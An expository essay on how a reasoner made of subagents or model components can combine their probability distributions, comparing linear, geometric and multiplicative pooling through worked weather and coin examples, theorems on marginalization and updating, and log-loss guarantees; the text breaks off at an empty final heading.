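# How a reasoner built from subagents should combine their probabilities

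## Minds made of parts, and three ways to combine their beliefs

Opinion pooling is the problem of combining several sets of probabilities into one. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on it since at least the 1960s, usually for groups of people, such as a panel of climate scientists who disagree but must give a government a single figure. The problem can also arise inside one reasoner. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a survey of the field, gives the example of a person whose different "selves" disagree about how safe mountaineering is, and who still has to decide whether to go on the hike.

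A reasoner like this is made of *components* (or *subagents*), each with its own probability distribution and, in some theories, its own goals. It needs a *pooling rule*, a function that combines the components' distributions into one distribution for the whole. Three of the best-known pooling rules can give different answers even to a question on which all the components agree.

### Why describe one reasoner as many

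One reason is uncertainty about which model of the world is right. Suppose a learner has two models of a river, one in which floods come at random and one in which they follow heavy snow, and the records so far fit both fairly well. Discarding the model that fits slightly worse would be rash, so Bayesian model averaging keeps both. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the forecast as a mixture of the models' separate forecasts, each weighted by that model's current probability. The components here are rival hypotheses, and the method assumes that exactly one of them is true.

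Engineers also build systems out of parts on purpose. A deep ensemble combines the predictions of several neural networks trained on the same task, and a mixture-of-experts language model contains sub-networks that specialise. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) lists other sources that can give an AI system two probabilities for the same yes/no question: two retrieved passages, two sampled solutions to a problem, or a generator and its critic. There is no settled practice for combining them. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still calls the choice between the two most common methods an open question. Unlike the river models, these modules need not be rivals. One may have information that another lacks, and each may be right given the information it has.

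In *Geometric Rationality*, a sequence of essays on the mathematics of rational choice, Garrabrant (2022) instead divides the reasoner into the people it might turn out to be. Garrabrant treats someone about to look at a tossed coin as two potential selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, each with a stake in the present decision in proportion to its probability. Garrabrant favours methods that share influence among these selves over methods that give it all to the most likely one. The methods that share influence include Nash bargaining (a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation), Kelly betting (a rule for how much of one's money to bet) and, arguably, Bayesian updating.

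Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a theory of agency that holds at every scale. He sees a company as made of people, a person as made of drives, and a drive as made of smaller drives, with the parts at each level both cooperating and competing. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) develop one mathematical version in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. An agent in their framework is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. For instance, they would model a preference for cats as a high probability of observations that involve petting one. The same distribution represents both beliefs and goals, so a rule for combining the subagents' beliefs also combines their goals. Bayesian model averaging combines beliefs without assuming that they are also goals.

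### Probabilities, evidence and odds

A probability distribution assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each outcome in a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of an event that includes several outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. For example, if rain has probability 0.3 and snow has probability 0.2, then wet weather has probability 0.5. A reasoner's *prior* is the distribution it starts from, and its *posterior* is the distribution it holds after taking some evidence into account.

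Bayes' rule leads from the first to the second. Write P(x) for the prior probability of outcome x, and P(E | x) for the probability of seeing evidence E if x is what happens. Then

P(x | E) = P(x) × P(E | x) ÷ P(E)

where P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is the sum of P(x) × P(E | x) over all the outcomes. Dividing by it makes the new numbers add up to 1 again.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 1/3 each to rain, snow and dry weather tomorrow, then looks at a satellite image. An image like this one appears with probability 0.40 the day before rain, and with probability 0.05 the day before either snow or dry weather. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.133 for rain and 0.017 for each of the others. Dividing by their sum, 0.167, gives posteriors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

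The same step is shorter in *odds*. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of some evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of rain started at 1 to 2. The image is eight times as probable if rain is coming as it is otherwise, so the new odds are eight times one half, or 4 to 1. Statisticians compare whole models in the same way. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) multiplies the prior odds between two models by a "Bayes factor" to get the posterior odds. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first model divided by its probability under the second.

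Odds also make it easy to combine evidence. If two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ratios of 8 and 3 combine to 24. If the second piece merely repeats the first, multiplying their ratios would wrongly count the same evidence twice.

### Three rules and one forecast

Suppose a reasoner has two components. Component A gives rain, snow and dry the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Component B gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

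The *linear pool* is the weighted arithmetic mean of the distributions:

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x)

The weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and sum to 1. With equal weights, rain gets (0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.45, snow gets the same, and dry gets 0.10.

The *geometric pool*, or logarithmic pool, takes the weighted geometric mean and then rescales:

P(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ ÷ Z

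The weights again sum to 1, and Z is the number that makes the results sum to 1. With two equal weights, the geometric mean is the square root of the product. Rain gets √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.283 before rescaling, snow gets the same, and dry gets √(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1. These add up to 0.666, and dividing by that gives 0.425, 0.425 and 0.150. This rule is common in machine learning, sometimes under another description. A neural network classifier usually produces raw scores, called logits, which a final step turns into probabilities. Razafindralambo and colleagues note that averaging the logits of several networks is equivalent to taking the geometric pool of their probabilities.

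The *multiplicative pool* needs one more ingredient, a prior π that the components share. It multiplies that prior by each component's ratio of posterior to prior, and rescales:

P(x) = π(x) × [P₁(x) ÷ π(x)] × … × [Pₙ(x) ÷ π(x)] ÷ Z

Each bracket measures how far a component has moved from the shared prior. With a uniform prior of 1/3, A multiplies the probability of rain by 2.4 and B multiplies it by 0.3, so rain gets 1/3 × 2.4 × 0.3 = 0.24 before rescaling. Snow gets the same. Both components multiply the probability of dry weather by 0.3, so it gets 0.03. After rescaling, the probabilities of rain, snow and dry weather are 0.471, 0.471 and 0.059. Bayes' rule would give the same answer if A had seen the satellite image above, B had seen independent evidence that favoured snow just as strongly, and one forecaster then used both. Tammet and colleagues state the conditions for a yes/no question: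 the reports are well calibrated, they start from the same prior, and the observations behind them are independent given the outcome.

Multiplying the components' probabilities directly, without correcting for the prior, counts the prior more than once unless it is uniform, in which case it cancels. If two components have learned nothing and both still hold a prior of 0.1 for snow and 0.9 for no snow, multiplying and rescaling gives snow a probability of about 0.012, although no evidence against snow has come in. Dietrich and List derive the correction from this case, by requiring that components with no private information leave the shared prior unchanged. Names for these formulas vary. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, use "multiplicative" for a wider family that has no correction for the prior, and other authors apply "product of experts" to more than one of these formulas.

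| | Rain | Snow | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Component B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear pool | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Geometric pool | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.150 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 |

Although A and B both give dry weather a probability of 0.1 (last column), only one rule leaves it at 0.10. Another raises it by half, and the third cuts it by about two fifths.

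The linear pool keeps dry at 0.1, since both components gave it 0.1. The geometric pool raises it, because a geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average when the components disagree. Rain and snow each get 0.283 instead of 0.45, while dry, on which the components agree, stays at 0.1. Rescaling the three numbers to sum to 1 then raises dry above 0.1. The multiplicative pool treats the two reports of 0.1 as separate evidence against dry weather. Each component started at 1/3 and went down to 0.1, and if they did so for independent reasons, the combined probability should be below 0.1.

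Razafindralambo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical "OR" and multiplying to a logical "AND". An outcome keeps a meaningful probability under an average if at least one component gives it one, but under a product only if all of them do. If a single component gives snow a probability of exactly zero, the geometric and multiplicative pools do too, however confident the other components are that it will snow. This is why the formal definitions of both rules usually require every component to give every outcome a positive probability.

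### Two properties that conflict

Theorists often study pooling by listing the properties a good rule should have and working out which rules have them. These three rules differ mainly in two such properties.

The first is *marginalization*. Suppose the reasoner only cares whether tomorrow is wet or dry. It could merge rain and snow into "wet" inside each component and then pool, or pool over all three outcomes and then merge. A rule has marginalization if both routes always give the same answer. Equivalently, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the components' probabilities for that event. This is attractive because it doesn't matter how finely the outcomes are divided. Adding "hail" to the list, for example, cannot shift the pooled probability of snow. Of the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools, only the linear pool has this property.

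The second is *commuting with updating*. Suppose both components learn the same new fact, for instance that the night stayed above freezing. Each could update by Bayes' rule before the reasoner pools them, or the reasoner could pool first and update the result. Albert Madansky (1964) called a pooling rule "externally Bayesian" if the order makes no difference, and *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) studies such rules. Dietrich and List warn that without this property, someone who controls when a fact arrives can steer the group's opinion. A single mind may contain no one trying to do this, but its beliefs would still depend on whether it happened to pool or update first. The geometric pool commutes with updating and the linear pool does not, at least while its weights stay fixed. The multiplicative pool commutes with updating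 if the prior in its formula is also updated on the shared evidence. If that prior stays fixed, the rule counts the evidence once for every component that received it.

A reasoner would like a rule with both properties, but standard results rule this out except in degenerate cases, such as letting one component decide everything. Genest showed in the 1980s that two appealing axioms of this kind leave only a rule that "ignores all but one of the opinions expressed". Elkin and Pettigrew reach a similar conclusion for rules that also respect unanimous agreement. If such a rule satisfies marginalization, it must be a linear pool, and a linear pool reliably commutes with updating only if one component has all the weight. The conflict requires at least three outcomes. With only two, there is nothing to merge and the geometric pool has both properties, so yes-or-no examples can hide the difficulty.

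### How one mind differs from a committee

Most of these results come from work on groups of people, and not all of the reasoning carries over.

The designer of an artificial reasoner may be able to inspect the evidence its components use, whereas the chair of a committee usually hears only conclusions and a rough account of the reasons. Tammet and colleagues describe an automated reasoning system, GK, that records which uncertain premises each of its proofs uses. Suppose one proof of a conclusion needs premises u and v, another needs v and w, and each premise holds independently with probability 0.8. Each proof then succeeds with probability 0.64. Someone who saw only those two figures and assumed the proofs were independent would calculate a probability of 0.87 that at least one succeeds. But both proofs fail if v is false, so the correct probability is 0.77. The designer can calculate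 this directly from the recorded premises, without a pooling rule. A large neural network keeps no such record, so designers of systems like that still have to choose a pooling rule.

Fairness also matters differently for a mind made of parts than for a committee. Dietrich and List distinguish two things people may want from a collective opinion, that it track the truth and that it represent the members fairly. A committee may reasonably give every member an equal say for the sake of fairness alone, but a module in a weather program has no obvious claim to fair representation. The subagent theories complicate this, since the parts they describe have stakes in what the whole does.

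Members of a committee can defend a pooled opinion in public as a compromise and still keep their own views. The components of a single reasoner share its actions, so the pooled probabilities have to serve for every decision it faces. Often the choice of pooling rule doesn't change the decision. If two components give a claim probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools (the last with a prior of one half) give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63, so a reasoner that acts on anything more likely than not does the same thing under all three. But if the action is worth taking only above 0.6, the reasoner acts only under the multiplicative pool. The rule can also change the decision in the weather example. Suppose a ticket to an open-air concert costs 1 and is worth 8 on a dry day and nothing otherwise, so it is worth buying when the probability of dry weather exceeds 0.125. Neither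 A nor B would buy it alone, and neither would a reasoner that uses the linear or multiplicative pool, but one that uses the geometric pool would.

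## The case for arithmetic averaging

The best argument for the linear pool applies when exactly one of the components is right. If the reasoner knew which one, it would adopt that component's probabilities. If it has only a probability that each component is right, the rules of probability require it to average the components' probabilities, using those as weights.

### Averaging as a theorem

Write Cᵢ for the claim that component i is right. Exactly one of these claims is true, so outcome x can happen in n separate ways: together with C₁, together with C₂, and so on. The probabilities of these ways add up to the probability of x:

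P(x) = P(x and C₁) + … + P(x and Cₙ)

Each term equals P(Cᵢ) × P(x | Cᵢ). If component i is right, the correct probability for x is the one that component i gives it, Pᵢ(x). So

P(x) = P(C₁)P₁(x) + … + P(Cₙ)Pₙ(x)

This is the law of total probability. It is also a linear pool in which each weight wᵢ is the probability that component i is right.

Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could concern the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has probability 0.30 on one reading and 0.80 on the other, and the readings are equally likely, its probability is the average, 0.55. They simulated this situation with five different pairs of reports. Each time, the claim was true as often as the average predicted, while the rival formulas' predictions were wrong.

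Bayesian model averaging applies the same identity to statistical models and lets the data set the weights. After data y, the weight of model Mₖ is

P(Mₖ | y) = P(Mₖ) × P(y | Mₖ) ÷ P(y)

where P(y) is the sum of the numerators over all the models. Start the random-flood and heavy-snow models of the river at equal weights. If the records are three times as probable under the snow model, the weights become 1/4 and 3/4. If the random model now gives a flood this spring a probability of 0.1 and the snow model gives it 0.3, the average is 0.25.

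Most models also have unknown parameters, such as the overall flood rate. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* therefore describes averaging first over the parameter values within each model and then over the models, and presents this procedure as a direct consequence of Bayes' theorem. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of forecasting research, classifies this procedure as a form of linear pooling.

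The most ambitious version is Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, whose components are, roughly, all the prediction rules a computer could approximate. Each rule gets a starting weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, so simpler rules start with more weight. No computer can run the full mixture, but theorists still build on it. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends it to a theory of learning among several agents.

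### Why grouping makes no difference

The linear pool has marginalization because the order of a double sum doesn't matter. For an event E that contains several outcomes x,

P(E) = Σₓ Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ Pᵢ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(E)

The left side pools first and then merges the outcomes in E. The right side merges them inside each component and then pools.

In the weather example, A and B both give dry weather a probability of 0.1, so their arithmetic average is 0.10. That average stays the same if rain and snow are merged into a single wet outcome with probability 0.9, if snow is split into light and heavy, or if wet weather is split into ten kinds. The geometric pool gives dry weather 0.150 when rain and snow are separate and 0.10 when they are merged.

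This is also convenient, because a reasoner can split a large problem into small ones and settle them one at a time. Dietrich and List make the same point about committees.

### Updating the weights

The linear pool's best-known fault is that its result can depend on whether the reasoner pools before or after updating. Suppose the reasoner learns that it will not rain tomorrow. If it has already pooled A and B, its probabilities are 0.45 for rain, 0.45 for snow and 0.10 for dry. Removing rain and rescaling gives a probability of 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.818 for snow.

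If A and B update before the reasoner pools their probabilities, A's probability for snow becomes 0.5, because it had assigned 0.1 to snow and 0.1 to dry. B's becomes 0.889, because it had assigned 0.8 to snow and 0.1 to dry. With equal weights, the average is 0.694, well below 0.818.

But equal weights are no longer appropriate. A gave "no rain" a probability of only 0.2, while B gave it 0.9. If the weights are the probabilities that A and B are right, then the news is evidence about them too, and Bayes' rule changes them in proportion to 0.2 and 0.9. The new weights are 2/11 for A and 9/11 for B, and

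2/11 × 0.5 + 9/11 × 0.889 = 0.818

The two routes agree again. They always do, because conditioning the linear pool on evidence E gives

P(x | E) = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(x and E) ÷ P(E) = Σᵢ [wᵢPᵢ(E) ÷ P(E)] × Pᵢ(x | E)

The term in square brackets is component i's new weight, which is its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence, rescaled. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Howard Raiffa (1968) and defend it with a horse race example. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, Fang thinks she probably lost, and they are otherwise equally expert. Both then read in the newspaper that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so it would be odd to keep giving the two equal weight when asking whether Sugar will win today.

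So the failure comes from fixed weights, which a bookmaker could also exploit, and not from averaging. Reweighting fixes it, but the reasoner then has to remember its weights, since it can't recover them from the components' current probabilities. The theorems that show a conflict between marginalization and commuting with updating therefore don't apply to it, because they cover only rules whose sole input is the current distributions. A committee might find it hard to justify remembered weights to its members, but a single mind can keep them with little difficulty.

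### A guarantee for any sequence of events

Reweighting has another benefit, and this one doesn't depend on any component being right. Suppose the reasoner makes a long series of predictions and scores each by its *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A certain and correct prediction has a loss of zero. In base 2, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 2 bits.

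Losses add up over time just as probabilities multiply, so the total loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the whole sequence. For a linear pool that reweights by Bayes' rule, that probability is

M(sequence) = w₁P₁(sequence) + … + wₙPₙ(sequence)

where the weights are the starting weights. No term in this sum is negative, so M(sequence) is at least as large as any single term wₖPₖ(sequence). Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

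total loss of the pool ≤ total loss of component k + log(1/wₖ)

This holds for every component, including whichever turns out best. With two components at equal weights, the pool's total log loss exceeds the better one's by at most 1 bit, however many predictions they make. With a thousand equally weighted components, the gap is at most about 10 bits. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, stress that the bound holds whatever the data.

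Suppose A and B repeat their forecasts for three days, which bring snow, snow and dry weather. The pool assigns a probability of 0.45 to snow on the first day. The weights then move to 1/9 for A and 8/9 for B, so the pool assigns 0.722 to snow on the second day. It assigns 0.1 to dry weather on the third. The product of these probabilities is 0.0325, a total loss of 4.94 bits, compared with 3.97 for B and 9.97 for A. The pool loses 0.98 bits more than B, just within the bound.

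The same bound applies to Solomonoff's mixture. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that if a fixed computable rule generates an infinite sequence, the mixture's errors on it add up to at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, pool whole Bayesian learners that differ in their priors or learning rates. If the reasoner scores each of K learners on its full predictive distribution, as log loss does, the extra loss stays on the order of log K however long the series. If it scores them on their average loss instead, the bound on the extra loss grows with the square root of the number of predictions. The same multiplication also describes bettors whose wealth serves as their weights.

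### When no component is right

Doing almost as well as the best component is of little use if all of them are bad. Suppose a coin is fair, but one component always gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other always gives it 0.1. An even blend would give the correct probability, 0.5. Reweighting multiplies the odds between the components by 9 for each head and divides them by 9 for each tail. If 100 tosses happen to produce 55 heads, the odds end at 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of the component that gives heads 0.9. The reweighted pool has a total loss of about 159 bits, compared with 100 for an even blend with fixed weights.

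With 45 heads, the weight would have concentrated just as strongly on the other component. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) reports the same behaviour in realistic models. When all the candidates are wrong, their posterior weights concentrate too readily on one, and a fresh sample from the same source can change which one. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, add that the weights can depend heavily on the width of a prior, even when that choice seems harmless. If a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, a prior with a spread of 10 is already nearly flat over that range. Widening it to 100 or 1,000 hardly affects the model's predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100.

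A modest reply is to reinterpret the weights. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) treats a model's weight as the probability that it is the most useful model in the set, so a weight near 1 means only that the model "seems less useless than the rest". This makes the weight less misleading, but the forecast in the coin example is just as bad.

A better reply is to keep the linear pool and change how it gets its weights. Yao and colleagues recommend *stacking*, which fits each model with one data point left out and checks the probability the model gives that point. After repeating this for every point, it picks the weights whose blend best predicts the omitted points. For the coin with 55 heads, stacking would give the two components weights of about 0.56 and 0.44, and the blend would give heads a probability of 0.55.

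A reasoner that predicts as it goes can do something similar. *Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) points out that ordinary Bayesian reweighting need not match the best blend, because the blends are not among its hypotheses. The reasoner could include them by treating every possible set of weights as a separate component. The result is still a linear pool, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a learner can limit its extra loss, relative to the best fixed blend, to an amount that grows logarithmically with time. The full calculation is slow with many components, so *Soft-Bayes* proposes a faster method that moves the weights only part of the way towards their Bayesian values at each step. Its guarantee is weaker, but its extra loss per prediction still shrinks towards zero.

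Sometimes the best component changes over time. Van Erven and colleagues predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, with one model that used only the previous character and another that used the previous two. The simpler model did better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. The richer model then predicted better, but the reweighted pool kept behaving like the simpler one until about character 310,000, when the richer model had erased that lead. They fix this by treating schedules as the rival hypotheses ("use the simple model until character 100,000, then the other"). Jun and Ohn use a simpler method called fixed share. After each update, the reasoner takes a small fraction of every component's weight and divides it equally among them all, so no weight falls to zero and a component that improves can recover quickly.

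### Lost independence

Averaging can make two events dependent even though every component treats them as independent. Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, imagines a central bank that will raise interest rates only if the damage would be limited in both the labour market and real estate. Laura gives limited damage a probability of 0.9 in the labour market and 0.1 in real estate, and Ray gives the reverse. Both give limited damage in both sectors a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so each treats the two events as independent. An equal-weight average gives limited damage a probability of 0.5 in each sector and 0.09 in both, but independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

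For two components, the gap has a simple formula:

P(X and Y) − P(X)P(Y) = w₁w₂ × [P₁(X) − P₂(X)] × [P₁(Y) − P₂(Y)]

Here it is 0.25 × 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.16. It is zero only if one component has all the weight or the components agree about one of the events.

If Laura and Ray hold rival theories, this dependence is correct. Suppose the damage to the labour market turns out to be limited. That is evidence for Laura's view, so its weight rises to 0.9. Her view makes limited damage in real estate unlikely, so the probability of that outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.18, as the pooled numbers imply. A reasoner that is unsure which of two theories is true should let news about one topic affect its view of another. Dietrich and List add that geometric and multiplicative pools don't generally preserve independence either, and they question whether a rule should preserve accidental independence.

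Hill's own complaints are harder to answer. Laura is the expert on labour and Ray on real estate. They agree on 0.09 for the pair because they disagree in opposite directions about the two sectors, with the less expert person giving the low number each time. Trusting each on their own subject would give 0.9 for both sectors, and 0.81 for the pair if the two are independent. The linear pool gives 0.09 whatever the weights. Nor can it give Laura more weight on labour and Ray more on real estate, because weights that vary from event to event can break the rules of probability. If A were the expert on rain and B on snow, and each got full weight on their own subject, rain and snow would both have a probability of 0.8. A defender of the linear pool has to concede this case, because its derivation assumed that one person was simply right, whereas Laura and Ray each know part of the answer.

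### Agreement that should count for more

The same assumption lies behind the most familiar objection. If two components both give a claim a probability of 0.7, every linear pool also gives it 0.7, although two independent reasons to believe something are usually better than one. If the prior is one half and the evidence is independent, multiplying the two odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.845. Tammet and colleagues calculate 0.94 for two reports of 0.8. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of it. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* concludes that a mean of any kind "almost never" makes efficient use of forecasters' differing information.

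More formally, suppose a reasoner would adopt the first expert's probability e₁ if it heard only that, the second's probability e₂ if it heard only that, and their average if it heard both. Elkin and Pettigrew report that no prior can support this policy unless the reasoner is certain that the experts will agree. When the reasoner has heard only e₁, its probability must equal the expected value of the average it would adopt after also hearing e₂, so its expected value for e₂ must be e₁. Likewise, when it has heard only e₂, its expected value for e₁ must be e₂. The expected values of e₁ × e₂, e₁² and e₂² are therefore all equal, which makes the expected value of (e₁ − e₂)² zero.

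Neither objection applies to rivals. If exactly one of two components is right and both give the claim a probability of 0.7, the claim's probability is 0.7 whichever one is right. A reasoner that thinks A has an even chance of being right would not adopt A's opinion outright after hearing only A. The objections show that the linear pool is the wrong rule for components that each hold part of the evidence, so its defenders need a way to tell those components from rivals.

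### Fair, or accurate?

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds but not on epistemic ones. It is fair to a group's members because the group's view on each question depends only on their views on that question, but it may not make proper use of the information behind those views. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when the members share all their information, and multiplicative pooling when each has private information.

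A defender of geometric pooling can answer that rival hypotheses inside one mind usually share their information but differ in how they interpret it. Dietrich and List favour the geometric pool in that situation because it preserves unanimous opinions and commutes with updating. But their verdict is about pools with fixed weights. The linear pool also preserves unanimous opinions, and it commutes with updating if its weights are updated by Bayes' rule.

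Elkin and Pettigrew give a more direct epistemic argument, a theorem that Pettigrew published in 2019. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth (1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others). If a pooled distribution is not a linear pool of the components, some other distribution has a lower expected score by every component's probabilities. No such alternative exists for a linear pool. In the weather example, by both A's and B's probabilities, the expected score is 0.585 for the linear pool, slightly lower than the 0.588 for the multiplicative pool and 0.589 for the geometric pool. The theorem also covers a wide class of other accuracy measures.

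The argument is strongest when the components have the same evidence. If A and B have each seen something the other has not, each one's expectations leave out some of the evidence that the reasoner could combine. Their agreement that the linear pool will be more accurate then carries much less weight.

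## The case for geometric averaging

A geometric pool commutes with updating even if its weights stay fixed, whereas a linear pool does so only if the reasoner stores the weights and revises them whenever evidence arrives. If the components all see the same evidence and agree about what it indicates, a reasoner that uses geometric pooling can pool them at any time, using only the fixed weights and their current probabilities.

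### Why shared evidence factors out

Suppose evidence E arrives, and let L(x) be the probability of seeing E if outcome x is what happens. Under Bayes' rule, component i multiplies each Pᵢ(x) by L(x) and rescales. The geometric pool then raises each result to the power wᵢ and multiplies them together. Leaving out the constants, which the final rescaling takes care of, this gives

[P₁(x)L(x)]^w₁ × … × [Pₙ(x)L(x)]^wₙ = P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ × L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

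The weights sum to 1, so the last factor is L(x). The right side is then the pool of the old distributions multiplied by L(x), which is what the reasoner would get by pooling first and updating afterwards. Dietrich and List give a short proof along these lines. The proof depends on the weights summing to 1. If two components each had a weight of 1, the last factor would be L(x)², and the reasoner would count the evidence twice.

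In the weather example, suppose the reasoner learns that it will not rain. If it has already pooled A and B, it removes rain and rescales, which gives snow a probability of 0.425 ÷ (0.425 + 0.150) = 0.739. If A and B update before pooling, A gives snow and dry 0.5 each, and B gives them 0.889 and 0.111. The geometric means are 0.667 and 0.236, and rescaling them also gives snow 0.739.

A thinks snow and dry weather are equally probable, and B thinks snow is eight times as probable as dry weather. The pooled odds of snow to dry weather are the geometric mean of 1 and 8, or 2.83 to 1, which gives snow a probability of 0.739 once rain is ruled out. Ruling out rain doesn't change these odds, because the components' opinions about rain never enter the calculation. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes it as a key property of the rule that eliminating some outcomes leaves the ratios among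 the others unchanged.

The proof assumes that every component assigns the same L(x). They must do so for "no rain", since each gives it a probability of 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. But the two models of the river assign different probabilities to the flood records, so there is no common factor to take out. The reasoner could avoid this problem by pooling over every combination of past records and future floods, but the list of outcomes would be much longer.

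The geometric pool isn't the only rule that commutes with updating. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) shows that it is the only rule that both commutes with updating and satisfies a "likelihood principle", under which the pooled ratio between two outcomes depends only on the components' probabilities for those two. Dietrich and List find extra axioms of this sort technical and not very compelling. They point out that the weights could vary with the components' opinions, as long as shared evidence never changed the weights.

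### One stream of evidence

These properties suit a mind whose parts all receive the same data. For example, several forecasting modules might read the same instruments but start from different priors, because engineers trained one on coastal records and another on mountain records. Each module can update without communicating with the others. When a decision comes up at noon, the reasoner pools their distributions. It can then update the pooled distribution until evening, or let the modules keep updating separately and pool them again in the evening. Both methods give the same result.

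*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) extends the standard betting arguments for Bayesian updating from individuals to groups, and concludes that a group should update its probabilities by conditioning on the evidence. If the members also condition on that evidence, only a rule that commutes with updating will keep the group's probabilities equal to the combination of theirs.

The case is much weaker if the components have private evidence. Suppose three modules each read a different instrument, and each reading favours snow by the same factor. The reasoner has three pieces of evidence, but a geometric pool would give them the weight of only one.

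Even with shared evidence, fixed weights have a drawback. A linear pool that reweights by Bayes' rule gives B more weight after the news and puts the probability of snow at 0.818, while the geometric pool leaves A with half the weight. If one of the two is simply right, keeping the weights fixed ignores good evidence about which one. A defender can reply that A has already ruled out rain, and that a component can be bad at predicting rain but good at telling snow from dry weather. That will be true of some components and not others. If the reasoner does change the weights in response to the news, the geometric pool no longer commutes with updating.

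Some modules may lag behind others in taking in evidence. A commenter on Alex Mennen's forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which argues against geometric averaging, simulated a similar situation. Simulated experts watched evidence on a yes/no question build up, but each stopped at a random time that neither they nor the person combining their forecasts knew. Copying the expert who stopped last would have been best. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to a geometric pool for a yes/no question, came closer to this than averaging the probabilities. Experts who stopped later tended to be more confident, and the geometric pool gives confident forecasts more influence.

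### Averaging logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the geometric pool into an ordinary weighted average:

log P(x) = w₁ log P₁(x) + … + wₙ log Pₙ(x) − log Z

Averaging several networks' logits gives their geometric pool. A classifier's logits are its log probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every outcome, and the final step, softmax, exponentiates the logits and rescales them, which removes the constant. Adding A's and B's logits without halving the sum would instead give the multiplicative pool with a uniform prior.

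The formula also leads to a guarantee about accuracy. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, compare pooling with the crude method of picking one component at random, in proportion to the weights, and using its forecast. Under log loss, the geometric pool guarantees the largest improvement over this method. In the weather example, picking A or B at random has an expected loss of 1.82 bits if it rains or snows and 3.32 bits if it stays dry. The geometric pool loses 1.23 and 2.73 bits, which is 0.59 bits less whatever the weather. The linear pool loses 0.67 bits less than random picking if it rains or snows, but no less if it stays dry.

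Compared with picking a component at random, geometric averaging reduces the average log loss by the same amount for every outcome, because log P(x) exceeds the average of the components' log probabilities by exactly −log Z. A forecast that reduced the loss more on one outcome would have to give another outcome a lower probability, and so reduce the loss less on that one. Picking a component at random is a low standard, though, and the result depends on using log loss. With the Brier score, the linear pool does best by the same criterion.

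Neyman and Roughgarden add that confident forecasts influence the geometric pool more than the linear pool. If one component gives a claim 0.1% and another gives it 50%, the equal-weight geometric pool is about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. If the first component is calibrated, events it gives 0.1% happen one time in a thousand, so it must have strong evidence against the claim. The second may have no evidence either way, in which case a result near 25% would mostly reflect its ignorance.

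### Learning the weights

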